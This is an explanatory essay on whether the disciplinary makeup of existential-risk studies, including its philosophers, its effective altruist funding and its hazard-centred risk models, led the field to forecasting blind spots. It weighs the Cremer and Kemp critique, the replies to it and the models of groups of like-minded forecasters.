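# Does the disciplinary makeup of existential-risk studies cause forecasting blind spots?

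## Existential-risk studies and the claim about its blind spots

Existential-risk studies is a research field that took shape in the early 2000s. Its researchers study which events could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future prospects, how likely each event is, and how governments, companies and scientists could prevent it. The usual subjects are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence, climate change, asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions.

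Critics of existential-risk studies, some of them members of the field, argue that it was founded mostly by philosophers and people close to technology, who gave too little weight to politics, institutions and economics. As a result, they say, the field missed developments it should have seen coming. The best-known critique of the founding outlook is a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers from inside the field. Whether the criticism is right is an open question, and it is hard to test because the field mostly studies events that have never happened.

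An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large loss of life or well-being worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. The threshold for "very large" is a matter of convention. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) set it at a loss of at least 10% of the world's population and mention a rival proposal of 25%. The 1918 influenza meets neither threshold, since it killed at most 5.4% of the people then alive. Covid-19 falls much further short, with about seven million deaths and upper estimates of 20 million.

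### How the field formed

Scientists worried about global catastrophe long before its study became a field. Veterans of the Manhattan Project started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. In 1972 the Club of Rome, whose members included economists, diplomats and officials as well as scientists, published *The Limits to Growth*, a warning about population, pollution and resources. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the field itself to a later paper, Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which grouped dangers that others had mostly studied separately. Bostrom was then in Yale's philosophy department and had also trained in computer science.

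Existential-risk researchers grouped these dangers together because of the size of the possible loss. Extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovered, would cut off everything humanity might have become. Beard and Torres trace this thinking to total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Total utilitarianism measures an outcome by the sum of all the well-being in it, so it counts people who might live in the future, and there could be a great many of them. Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Neither view has wide support outside the field.

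Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The first money came from James Martin, whose gift of more than £70 million was then the largest in the university's history, according to *the misfit prodigy*, an account of the institute's beginnings. Only a small part of it went to Bostrom's group. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024) lists the founding disciplines as philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, so economics was included from the start, at least nominally. Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute for most of its existence, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He credits the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk and *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited that year by Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, with drawing an academic community together.

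Other centres followed. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, list the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2011), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (2012) and the Future of Life Institute (2014), among others.

Effective altruism enlarged existential-risk studies, though it did not create the field. The movement began with charities against global poverty, and its members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them later adopted *longtermism*. Longtermists argue that most of the people who will ever live will live in the future, so anyone who wants to help as many people as possible should work on the future, most obviously by preventing extinction. This brought the field recruits and money. Up to 2016, the Oxford institute got 60% of its funds from the Oxford Martin School, 20%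 from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Beard and Torres thought that by about 2020 a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. They know the field, but this was their impression and they did no count.

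Beard and Torres describe a later wave of researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, who spend less time on what might hit humanity and more on why societies are fragile when something does. One Cambridge team that published a classification of global catastrophes in 2018 had a philosopher of science, an ecologist, a disaster lawyer, a computational geneticist, a conservation biologist and a cosmologist. The team was mixed, but the lawyer was its only member from law or the social sciences.

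Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the institute closed on 16 April 2024, with a statement that attributed the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds". Sandberg concedes that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics, but bad relations between one institute and its faculty are weak evidence about anyone's forecasting.

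### Misses and blind spots

A group of forecasters has a *blind spot* when it repeatedly misses the same class of developments, rather than just making the occasional errors that every forecaster makes. These misses come in three kinds, which leave different evidence.

An *omission* is a question that nobody asked. For years, the field's discussion of volcanoes was about super-eruptions. Sundaram and Mani describe how a 2021 study led by Mani then drew attention to smaller eruptions, which could do worldwide damage if they happened near busy shipping lanes and submarine cables. Omissions leave no forecasts to score, so finding them requires looking for what the field has not discussed.

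*Underweighting* a risk means considering it but ranking it too low. In 2002, Bostrom wrote about regions that fail to build institutions able to support growth, and about the chance that progress might stall for good. He judged such outcomes much less probable than sudden extinction, and advised readers not to let them "play a dominant role in our thinking at this point". If failing institutions turn out to be the greater danger, he underweighted them.

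A *misestimate* is a wrong answer to a question that people did ask. In the same paper, Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. The nanotechnology he had in mind was microscopic machines that copy themselves and eat the biosphere. By 2020, Beard and Torres thought it unlikely that anyone would build such machines within the next few decades. Bostrom offered his ranking as a basis for discussion and put no date on it, so it can't simply be called false. But it looks like a misestimate, and about technology, where the critics would expect the field to be at its best.

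### From training to forecasts

Disciplinary makeup means the mix of academic training and professional background among the people who do and direct the research. The claim that it causes blind spots has three steps: training gives people their concepts and methods, these direct their attention to some dangers and away from others, and what they pay attention to determines what they forecast.

A typical tool of the field is expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. To apply it to a danger, a researcher must state the danger as an event with a probability. This is easier for an asteroid impact than for a slow loss of competence in government or a shift in which companies control a technology, so dangers of the latter kind may drop out of the comparison before anyone has judged them unimportant. Beard and Torres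 take up a related point from Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who also does research in philosophy and public policy. She argues that researchers in the field prefer "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline. They neglect "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion, mass unemployment and unsustainable public finances, which build up slowly and need several very different disciplines at once.

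Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who work in the field, agreed in 2018 that research had typically dealt with discrete "knock out" events, and they warned that too strong a focus on some kinds of risk can blind people to others. That warning can apply to a focus on different kinds of risk. They drew it from critics who saw general artificial intelligence as the distraction and called speculation about it "somewhat premature".

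The evidence that the field's disciplinary makeup shaped its methods and topics is weaker than it looks. Beard and Torres say that early researchers took the habit of listing hazards one by one from the natural scientists who had warned about nuclear war and pollution, though critics tend to blame it on the philosophers. Bostrom's founding paper also addressed politics. It discussed how an arms race in nanotechnology could give each state a reason to strike first, and it listed a repressive world government among the scenarios that deserved serious planning. The critics therefore need a narrower claim, that social scientists would have brought other methods and that these would have led to other forecasts.

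If the founders' own interests decided both whom they hired and what they studied, disciplinary makeup and blind spots would be correlated without either causing the other. At Oxford, though, the makeup was partly an accident of where the institute was housed. Sandberg writes that the institute could hardly ever make a senior appointment if the candidate's home discipline belonged to a faculty other than philosophy.

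If the chain holds, four things should be true.

1. The field's misses cluster in politics, economics and institutions more than in technology. People should make fewer mistakes about the things they attend to. A fair count has to include omissions, since a group that seldom forecasts politics will seldom be on record as wrong about it.

2. Groups with more social scientists did better on the same questions. The questions have to be the same, or the comparison only shows what each group chose to work on.

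3. Within the field, people with training in social science caught more than their colleagues did. This comparison holds funding and surroundings roughly constant. Its weakness is selection, because a political scientist who joins a group of longtermists may be an unusual political scientist.

4. The misses changed as the makeup changed. The Oxford institute started a programme on the governance of AI in 2017 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and it grew into the institute's largest team. Political omissions should have become rarer after that.

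The order of events matters a good deal for the fourth prediction. Sandberg says the institute set up the governance programme because its members had become convinced that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough. By his account, attention shifted before the hiring, which is the reverse of the proposed causal order.

### Rival explanations

Suppose that the field did miss a run of political and economic developments. Its disciplinary makeup is one possible reason among several.

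The simplest alternative explanation is that the researchers left some subjects out on purpose. Bostrom set aside global recessions, "even major ones", along with moderate global warming and even a world war with conventional weapons, as terrible things from which humanity could recover. *Calamity Theory*, in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, faults him for setting the bar so high that planetary violence and mass suffering fall below it. That choice may be objectionable, but a researcher who openly excludes recessions does not have a blind spot about them. One can check this explanation by discarding every development that falls short of the field's own threshold and seeing which misses remain. A failure to foresee how states would compete over a dangerous technology would still count. The check is imperfect because a political crisis can make extinction more likely without threatening it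 directly. The threshold also came from a philosophical argument, so training may have influenced the choice of focus too.

Funding could also explain the pattern. With so few funders, researchers may study what those funders care about. If so, topics should change when the funding changes, even if the staff stays the same, and groups with a similar makeup but different funders should have different gaps. The Oxford institute is one small example. From 2013 to 2016, Amlin paid it to study whether insurers who all rely on the same imperfect catastrophe models endanger the whole financial system. A group in a philosophy department took up this question about economics and institutions because a company brought it to them. Sandberg adds that the work "was not a natural fit", and researchers elsewhere in Oxford later took it over. The funding changed what the group studied for a while, but the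 group then seems to have returned to its own interests. Beard and Torres also worry that scholars may have kept quiet about their criticisms for fear of losing resources, but they give no cases.

Longtermist convictions may shape what researchers look for far more than their degrees do. Similarities of nationality, class or sex may do the same in a field whose researchers work mostly in a few rich countries. The most informative cases are people whose outlook is unusual for their discipline, such as economists and political scientists who are committed longtermists, and philosophers who are not. If the longtermist economists missed the same things as the longtermist philosophers, their degrees made little difference to what they overlooked.

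Finally, politics may be hard for anyone to forecast. In that case political scientists, intelligence analysts and *superforecasters* (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, whatever their field) should have missed much the same things at the time. Of the rival explanations, this one most weakens the obvious argument for the claim, which is to list political surprises that the field failed to foresee. We would expect such a list whether the field's makeup was at fault or nobody could have done better. Telling the two apart requires comparing the field with other people who faced the same questions.

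## The published criticisms and the replies to them

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existential-risk studies has no sound method for studying its own subject. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They later reissued the paper as a book chapter and made the same case in their summary (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

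Cremer and Kemp's paper is mostly about moral values and ways of assessing risk. They discuss the field's disciplines in a couple of sentences near the end, and they list no events that researchers failed to foresee. Anyone using the paper as evidence about forecasting has to infer its implications from arguments written mainly for another purpose.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the *techno-utopian approach*, a cluster of ideas that they trace to Bostrom's early papers. It combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism and *strong longtermism*, the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is expected to have the best effects on the far future. Its proponents believe that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, much of it in the lives of posthuman beings. In their view, losing that future, or never becoming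 able to reach it, would be an existential catastrophe, so preventing that catastrophe is an overwhelming duty and may justify exceptional measures.

If there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will one day exist, a figure that Cremer and Kemp take from Bostrom, the expected number of future lives is 10⁵². Lowering the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰) is then worth 10³² lives, which far outweighs anything a government could do for the eight billion people alive now.

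The approach also affects what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's later typology counts any failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would therefore qualify, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. They doubt that many people would agree. They note that even among philosophers, only 23.6% in one survey identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism.

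This is mostly an argument about values. A person can hold rare moral views and still forecast well, and Cremer and Kemp accept that the rarity of a view has no bearing on whether it is correct. But values affect the forecasts through the definition of an existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of such a catastrophe in the next century. Two people who agree about every event of the coming century could still disagree about that number if only one of them considers permanent technological stagnation a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp add that nobody knows how to check the accuracy of such an estimate.

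The values might also influence which dangers people study. In the discussion under Cremer's forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021; "EA" is effective altruism), a commenter who makes grant recommendations gave a reason to doubt that they matter much here. The commenter imagined someone with no interest in transhumanism, who wants eight billion ordinary humans to live happily on Earth for 100,000 years and gives future generations 1% of the weight of the present one. If people live for 80 years, that future contains ten trillion of them. Discounted to 1%, they still count for 100 billion, more than twelve times the present population. This person would disagree with Bostrom about stagnation but would still make preventing extinction a high priority.

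According to Cremer, some reviewers denied that such an approach existed, or said that if it did, it did not dominate the field. She and Kemp had called it an "ideal type", a simplified description that no single text fits completely, just as "capitalism" covers economies that differ a good deal. They based their claim that it was dominant on the best-known popular books and on citation counts. In May 2021, Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had a combined 1,046 citations on Google Scholar, while a rival framework published by Liu, Lauta and Maas in 2018 had 24.

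That is decent evidence about whose definitions people cite, but weaker evidence about how they reason, since critics cite Bostrom too and his first paper had a head start of sixteen years. An ideal type is also hard to refute, because its defenders can treat any text that doesn't fit as a variation. One sympathetic commenter thought most recent work on longtermism did not depend on space expansion or total utilitarianism.

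### Two ways to assess a risk

The best material for a claim about forecasting is in the part on risk assessment. Most texts in the field, say Cremer and Kemp, use a *hazard-centred model*. Their writers pick a few threats, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid strikes, and ask how likely each one is and whether it could end humanity. Climate scientists and disaster researchers divide a risk into four parts:

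- the *hazard*, which is the damaging event itself
- *exposure*, meaning the people and things in its path
- *vulnerability*, meaning how easily those people and things come to harm
- the *response*, including any damage that the remedy does

They also study how one failure sets off others. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses a version of this model.

Cremer and Kemp give two examples of what a hazard-centred assessor would miss. The first is the moderate volcanic eruption. Ord keeps to the field's old focus on super-eruptions, which makes sense for someone who ranks eruptions by magnitude, since only the largest could plausibly threaten everyone directly. The second example is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It poses little direct threat, so it wouldn't make the list either. The authors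 do not take the examples apart, but with all four parts filled in they would look something like this:

| Part of the risk | Moderate eruption near shipping lanes and submarine cables | Cooling the planet with aerosols |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An eruption far below the size of a super-eruption | A war, solar flare or eruption that stops the spraying for a long time |
| Exposure | Ships, cables and everyone who depends on them | Nearly everyone, since the spraying affects the whole climate |
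| Vulnerability | Few alternative routes, so local damage spreads through trade and communications | The more warming the particles mask, the more sharply temperatures rise when they are gone |
| Response | Rerouting and repair, which may go well or badly | Restarting the spraying, itself a response to warming, in the middle of another disaster |

If moderate eruptions were a hundred times as common as super-eruptions and each did a hundredth of the harm, the two kinds would cause equal expected damage. A strong longtermist might still give moderate eruptions very little weight, because harm on that scale might leave humanity's long-term future intact. Whether moderate eruptions belong on the list therefore depends partly on values.

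Whether such an eruption could do worldwide damage doesn't depend on anyone's values, though, and a researcher who never asks about exposure is unlikely to predict that damage. So the choice of model can lead researchers to miss a whole class of risks, as the claim about blind spots requires. Cremer and Kemp make a good case that the four-part model includes more of what matters, but they don't compare accuracy, which leaves open whether people who use it make better forecasts. A longer list of causes also gives forecasters more chances to make mistakes.

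The knowledge missing in these examples belongs to disaster research and climate science. Disaster researchers study institutions and poverty, so the examples partly support the critics, but they are poor evidence that existential-risk studies lacked economists.

Researchers inside the field had already proposed broader models. In 2018 Avin and colleagues, the mixed Cambridge team, classified global catastrophes by the critical system under threat, the way the harm spreads around the world and the failure to prevent or contain it. In the same year Liu, Lauta and Maas proposed looking at hazards, vulnerabilities and exposure. Cremer and Kemp credit both papers but complain that hardly anyone used them and that neither dealt with the harm a response can do. A team with an ecologist and a disaster lawyer produced one of these frameworks, which slightly supports the critics. But the slow uptake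 suggests that hiring such people is not enough if their colleagues carry on as before.

### Direct risks and risk factors

Ord's framework is more moderate than Bostrom's. He separates *risks*, which could destroy humanity's potential directly, from *risk factors*, which make such destruction more likely. Ord thinks risk factors deserve some resources but gives priority to direct risks. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody understands human society or the Earth system well enough to separate the two so neatly.

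Climate change is Cremer and Kemp's main case. Some researchers have added up its predicted effects, asked whether the total would kill everyone, and concluded that climate change is not an existential risk. Cremer and Kemp think the question should instead be how much warming adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world at the time, and by what routes. One route is their aerosol example, in which governments start spraying in response to warming, a nuclear war stops the spraying, and temperatures then jump just when the survivors are least able to cope. An analyst who assessed the warming, the war and the spraying separately would underestimate the risk from each.

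They also predict a bias toward speculative dangers. When there is plenty of data about a danger, as there is with climate change, the data rule out many stories about how it could kill everyone. When there is little data, fewer stories can be ruled out, so the more speculative danger can look like the more complete threat. They warn that people who search for a single hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". Advanced AI is their chief example of a danger that researchers rank highly on thin evidence. This claim about forecasting could turn out to be wrong, and it dates from 2021, when the evidence about AI was much thinner than it later became.

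One of Cremer and Kemp's supporting arguments counts against the larger claim about disciplines. To show how poorly complex societies are understood, they observe that forecasters struggle to predict GDP even a year ahead and reliably get population growth wrong, although they know all the variables that matter. If economists and demographers do so badly with their own subjects, it isn't obvious that including more of them would have prevented errors in existential-risk studies. Cremer and Kemp do think that scholars can identify some long-term trends, and they mention the historian Walter Scheidel, who argues that inequality within countries keeps growing until a plague, a revolution, a mass-mobilisation war or the collapse of the state reduces it. A historian like Scheidel might have drawn the field's attention to slow pressures, even without being able to predict when a crisis would occur.

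### Technological determinism

*Technological determinism* is the view that technologies arrive largely regardless of political choice. Cremer and Kemp suspect that it underlies the hazard-centred model, though they concede that the model's users rarely state it. The closest statement they offer is Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", that people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities unless technological development ceases. Someone who believes this has little reason to study who wants a technology, who pays for it or how a government might stop it, and is left with the question of whether protective inventions will come before dangerous ones.

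Here Cremer and Kemp come closest to explaining how a field could neglect politics and economics. In this explanation, an assumption about technology makes studying the political causes of a danger seem like a waste of time, so researchers don't study them and then make worse predictions about what states and companies will do. Cremer and Kemp make every part of this argument except the claim about worse predictions. They say that political and economic causes get less attention, but they are more interested in the policies this rules out, including any attempt to stop the development of AI, than in its effect on forecasts.

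They give some historical counterexamples. In the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 treaty then banned hostile weather modification, and research on it seems to have declined. In the early industrial revolution, factory owners adopted coal-fired steam engines even though water mills worked better and broke down less. The advantage of steam was that owners could build in towns, where there were many desperate people to employ. Both cases show politics or economics affecting which technology people used. The treaty is the weaker example, because states may find it easy to give up a weapon that was never much use to them.

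The objection that Cremer and Kemp leave out the other side's answers is strongest on *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Many people in the field favour this approach, but Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear why it should be more feasible than outright bans. Rubi, a commenter on Cremer's post, found that hard to accept because they had consulted more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics, and Rubi thought at least one must have made the case for it.

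Cremer replied that there were arguments for the policy, but not the peer-reviewed support one would want for a cornerstone of policy. She added that nobody expected the field's own key texts to answer every possible counterargument. Rubi answered that the paper needed to address only the most obvious ones. Rubi's position is stronger, because the paper tells readers that a popular policy lacks a good defence without presenting the defence its supporters would give. Still, the paper's argument persuaded some people, including the commenter who makes grant recommendations, who put less weight on technological determinism after reading it but disagreed with much else.

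Determinism is also hard to blame on a lack of political science. Cremer and Kemp describe a more sophisticated version of it, in which military and economic competition more or less forces states to build any technology that offers a large strategic advantage. They also remark that neorealist assumptions are common in techno-utopian research. Neorealism is a theory of international relations in which states act as they do because they compete for security in a world with no government above them. So the field did use political theory, but mostly of one kind. Hiring a neorealist would have reinforced the assumption that Cremer and Kemp object to. Fixing the problem they describe would require political scientists who disagree with one another or with the people already in the field.

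### What Cremer and Kemp say about disciplines

The paper ends by arguing for democracy in how the field does its research and how governments act on it. Cremer and Kemp argue that everyone has a stake in decisions about humanity's future, and that ordinary voters would refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a slightly better chance of an intergalactic utopia. Both are reasons to give the public a say even if it forecasts poorly.

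Cremer and Kemp's other reason does concern forecasting. They cite work by Hong and Page, including a theorem about when a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individual problem-solvers. They conclude that researchers would make more accurate predictions if the field invited cognitive diversity, flattened its hierarchies and avoided conflicts of interest. Whether the theorem supports that conclusion depends on the theorem's conditions. Cremer and Kemp also say that the field is homogeneous, to varying degrees, in income, class, ideology, age, ethnicity, gender, nationality, religion and professional background. On professional background, they write that existential-risk studies is "at the highest levels dominated by analytic moral philosophers".

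They give no count or source for this and don't explain which positions make up the highest levels. They also don't say the same about mathematicians or computer scientists. They bring up technology people mainly when naming donors, such as Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and when likening techno-utopian ideas to those of Silicon Valley. As a remedy, they propose bringing in thinkers "with different values and beliefs", which a department could do by hiring philosophers who disagree with Bostrom.

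Some reviewers told Cremer that the community's members already thought in very diverse ways. By her account, they offered no more evidence for this than she and Kemp had for the opposite. The commenter who makes grant recommendations asked which kind of diversity Cremer and Kemp most wanted to increase, and what it would mean to "democratise" research. The commenter thought almost everyone in the field would welcome colleagues from other disciplines, and that presumably nobody wanted randomly chosen citizens to do the research. Cremer and Kemp suggest that citizens' assemblies could review policy recommendations. That might make the policies more legitimate, but the assemblies would be judging proposals based on forecasts made by others. Rubi pointed out that Cremer and Kemp don't explain how future generations, who can't attend an assembly, would take part.

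Rubi's broadest complaint was that the paper covers too much and often asserts a point, with a citation or two, where it needs an argument. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to raise open questions, much like a research agenda, and that a narrower one would no longer have critiqued the whole approach. That is a fair defence of the paper's breadth, but it doesn't justify the remark about philosophers, which is an unsupported factual claim about who runs the field.

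They also worry that governments will use the fear of extinction to justify emergency powers. They cite Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which he argues that if some invention will by default destroy civilisation, the only protection might be worldwide surveillance and preventive policing. A commenter under Cremer's post objected that Bostrom never claimed to know that the hypothesis was true, and quoted a long passage in which he discusses how despots could abuse such a system. Cremer answered that what mattered was how readers would take the paper, since Bostrom had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. She may be right about the readers, but the passage is evidence against the claim that the founding philosophers didn't think about political abuse, even if Bostrom gave it too little weight.

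### The dispute over funding

Cremer wrote that she and Kemp "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper, which went through 28 versions. Several people, often senior scholars, had tried to stop them from publishing it. By her account, these people feared above all that criticism of central figures in effective altruism would cost them and their institutions grants from Open Philanthropy and similar funders. Cremer added that she did not know whether their fears were justified. The same people had denied that any techno-utopian approach dominated the field, but if they feared offending funders who favoured that approach, they must have thought it had considerable influence.

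Funders replied publicly in the thread. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry about what happened and offered to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. One grantmaker promised that the paper would not be "a black mark" against the authors or their institutions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had predicted a hostile reaction from funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said the organization was interested in paying for critiques.

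The replies deserve some weight because breaking a public promise of that kind would be embarrassing, but they aren't evidence of how anyone made earlier grants. Cremer named no grant that a funder had refused or withdrawn over criticism, and the pressure she described came from colleagues. The two accounts are compatible, since researchers can censor themselves because of what they imagine a funder wants, and the funder may never hear about it.

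Another explanation for the hostility, raised later in the thread, was Émile Torres's involvement. The paper had begun as a draft by Kemp and Torres, Beard's co-author on the history of the field. Torres had since become a fierce public opponent of longtermism, and some commenters thought it deceptive not to have mentioned the connection. Cremer said that she had joined in December 2020, that she and Kemp had parted from Torres over tone and content, and that none of the conversations she had complained about concerned Torres.

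Cremer's account is one-sided, but it gives the kind of example that Beard and Torres lacked when they raised the same worry. It also makes the claim about disciplines harder to test. If researchers held back criticisms that they thought would be unwelcome, some apparent blind spots in the published work may be problems that they saw but chose not to write about. Adding more political scientists with the same funders might not have changed this, because they might have held back too.

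### The wider charge

*Doing EA Better* (2023), a very long forum post by about ten anonymous effective altruists, is the source of the accusation that covers mathematicians and technologists as well as philosophers. It describes the average effective altruist as a young white man called Sam who "studied analytic philosophy, mathematics, computer science, or economics at an elite university". The description is satirical in places, with references to vegan ready-meals and branded hoodies, and the post gives no count of degrees. It also describes effective altruism rather than existential-risk studies, although most of the writers worked on existential risk and took most of their examples from it. Because the list of degrees includes economics, the post doesn't support the claim that the field went wrong for lack of economists.

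Unlike Cremer and Kemp, the writers speak of blind spots, and they cite the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major funder of effective altruist causes. They quote the economist Tyler Cowen as saying that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund, FTX's charitable arm, had foreseen the threat to the fund's own existence. Cowen asked why anyone should trust these people about far more complex and distant dangers if they had missed one so close to them.

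*Doing EA Better* reports that one entrant in a contest for criticisms of effective altruism warned about the ethical and political risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The entry won nothing, and its author had used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career. When another member posted a comment giving reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried, readers voted it down heavily and the commenter eventually deleted it. A few people had therefore raised the concern, but the community gave it too little weight. This suggests that money and loyalty are more likely causes than members' academic training.

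The writers complain that effective altruists have almost entirely ignored disaster risk reduction, futures studies, and science and technology studies, which examines how society and technology shape each other. They also think the movement trusts experts selectively, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's standing in his field when he warns that AI could threaten humanity, but ignoring or even mocking the climate scientists Tim Lenton and Johan Rockström when they give similar warnings about the Earth system. If this is accurate, bringing in more climate scientists would achieve little, since their colleagues would discount what they said. The writers blame "value-alignment", by which they mean agreement with a whole package of beliefs and not just with the aim of doing good. They say that organisations often prefer inexperienced people who share the package to outside experts who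 don't. On their account, the narrow range of degrees is partly a result of these shared convictions, which decide who gets hired and whom people listen to.

Some of this criticism rests on personal experience that the writers couldn't document because they were anonymous. But they had finished most of the text before FTX collapsed, so it is not simply hindsight.

### Calls for pluralism

In May 2023 the Oxford and Cambridge centres held a joint workshop on pluralism. *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023), drawn up by some of those who attended, recognised that the field had not yet achieved the variety of methods and perspectives it needed. The eighteen signatories included Sandberg, from Bostrom's institute, so the complaint was no longer confined to the field's critics. They thought the field often neglected science and technology studies,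 political science, peace and conflict studies, archaeology, anthropology and sociology, but they did not list economics.

The signatories mainly argue that researchers should hedge by pursuing several methods, because evidence about existential risk is too sparse for anyone to make a decisive case for one. Investors who can't tell which shares will do well buy many for the same reason. This argument does not require that philosophers have missed anything. It gives a good reason to expect that a varied field would be less likely to miss everything at once, but no reason to expect an anthropologist to forecast better than a philosopher. The signatories accept that variety would take time and money and would make it harder for the field to agree on priorities.

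The first commenter under the statement found it vague and asked for a list of what was underrepresented and a list of what should stay underrepresented. The first request was a little unfair, since the text already names the six disciplines. Nobody supplied the second list. Cremer and Kemp had criticised John Halstead's conclusion that climate change is not an existential risk. Halstead went further than the first commenter, saying that every appeal to diversity he had seen on the forum was really an appeal to join left-wing movements, and that people who truly believed differences were a strength would want more Trump supporters. Gideon Futerman, the statement's principal author, called the accusation false and disrespectful.

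Halstead's tone was harsh, but his point has some merit. Cremer and Kemp had included ideology among the ways in which the field is too uniform. If differences in outlook improve forecasts, political differences should help too, perhaps more than differences in degree subject. The signatories did not say which political views they would recruit. Another commenter, who seemed to know the Cambridge centre well, raised a more practical concern that activist groups there already drowned out quieter unconventional researchers, and that a field that simply opened its doors might end up hearing mostly from the loudest newcomers. Futerman agreed that this would be hard to avoid and hoped that spreading funding decisions among more people would help. Neither he nor his critics named a development that scholars in the six neglected disciplines had predicted and existential-risk researchers had missed.

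## Models and experiments on groups that think alike

People with similar training are likely to make the same mistakes because they learn the same methods, read the same authors and use the same historical comparisons. Whatever leads one of them to guess too low will probably lead the others to do the same. Averaging their forecasts then does little to reduce the error, because averaging only cancels errors in opposite directions.

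### How a worse forecaster can improve a group

Suppose several people forecast the same number, and the group's forecast is the average of theirs. Lu Hong and Scott Page, who study how groups solve problems, use an equation that they call the *diversity prediction theorem*:

squared error of the group's forecast = average squared error of its members − variance of their forecasts

The variance is the average squared distance between each member's forecast and the group's, and Hong and Page use it to measure diversity. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) points out that the equation is a version of Pythagoras's theorem, so it holds for any set of forecasts. In these examples the true value is 10.

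| Forecasts | Group's forecast | Average squared error of members | Variance | Squared error of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 25.7 | 0.7 | 25 |
| 4, 5, 15 | 8 | 28.7 | 24.7 | 4 |
| 4, 5, 0 | 3 | 53.7 | 4.7 | 49 |

Everyone in the first group guesses too low. If someone who says 15 replaces the person who said 6, the members become less accurate on average, since the newcomer is off by 5 and the person who left was off by 4. But the newcomer guesses too high, which offsets some of the others' error, so the group's squared error falls from 25 to 4. Any newcomer with a forecast between 6 and 36 would have reduced the group's error.

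A newcomer who says 0 also makes the group more diverse, but much less accurate. Romaniega's main complaint is that people who use the equation treat accuracy and diversity as if they could be changed separately. Both depend on the same forecasts, so changing one usually changes the other. The group that says 4, 5 and 0 is less like-minded than the first group and further from the truth, although Page once told students that the madness of crowds comes from like-minded people who are all wrong. Elsewhere, as Romaniega acknowledges, Page wrote that picking the three most diverse people makes even less sense than picking the three most accurate.

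Existential-risk studies would therefore gain from political scientists whose errors offset the philosophers' errors. But if both groups overestimate how fast governments react to a new technology, and the political scientists overestimate it more, hiring them makes the average forecast worse.

### What twenty similar forecasters are worth

The diversity prediction theorem describes one set of forecasts after the truth has come out. Predicting how well a group will do over many questions requires knowing how closely its members' errors move together. Take *n* forecasters who are equally accurate and have no consistent lean in either direction. Each one's error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is the sum of *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1)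 covariances, divided by *n*², which simplifies to

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term. The first, the error they share, does not change with the size of the group. With twenty forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.62σ². The variance for *n* independent forecasters would be σ²/*n*, so the twenty are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Adding eighty more of the same kind would raise that only to about 1.7. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same conclusion for information sources in general and described the upper limits as "remarkably low".

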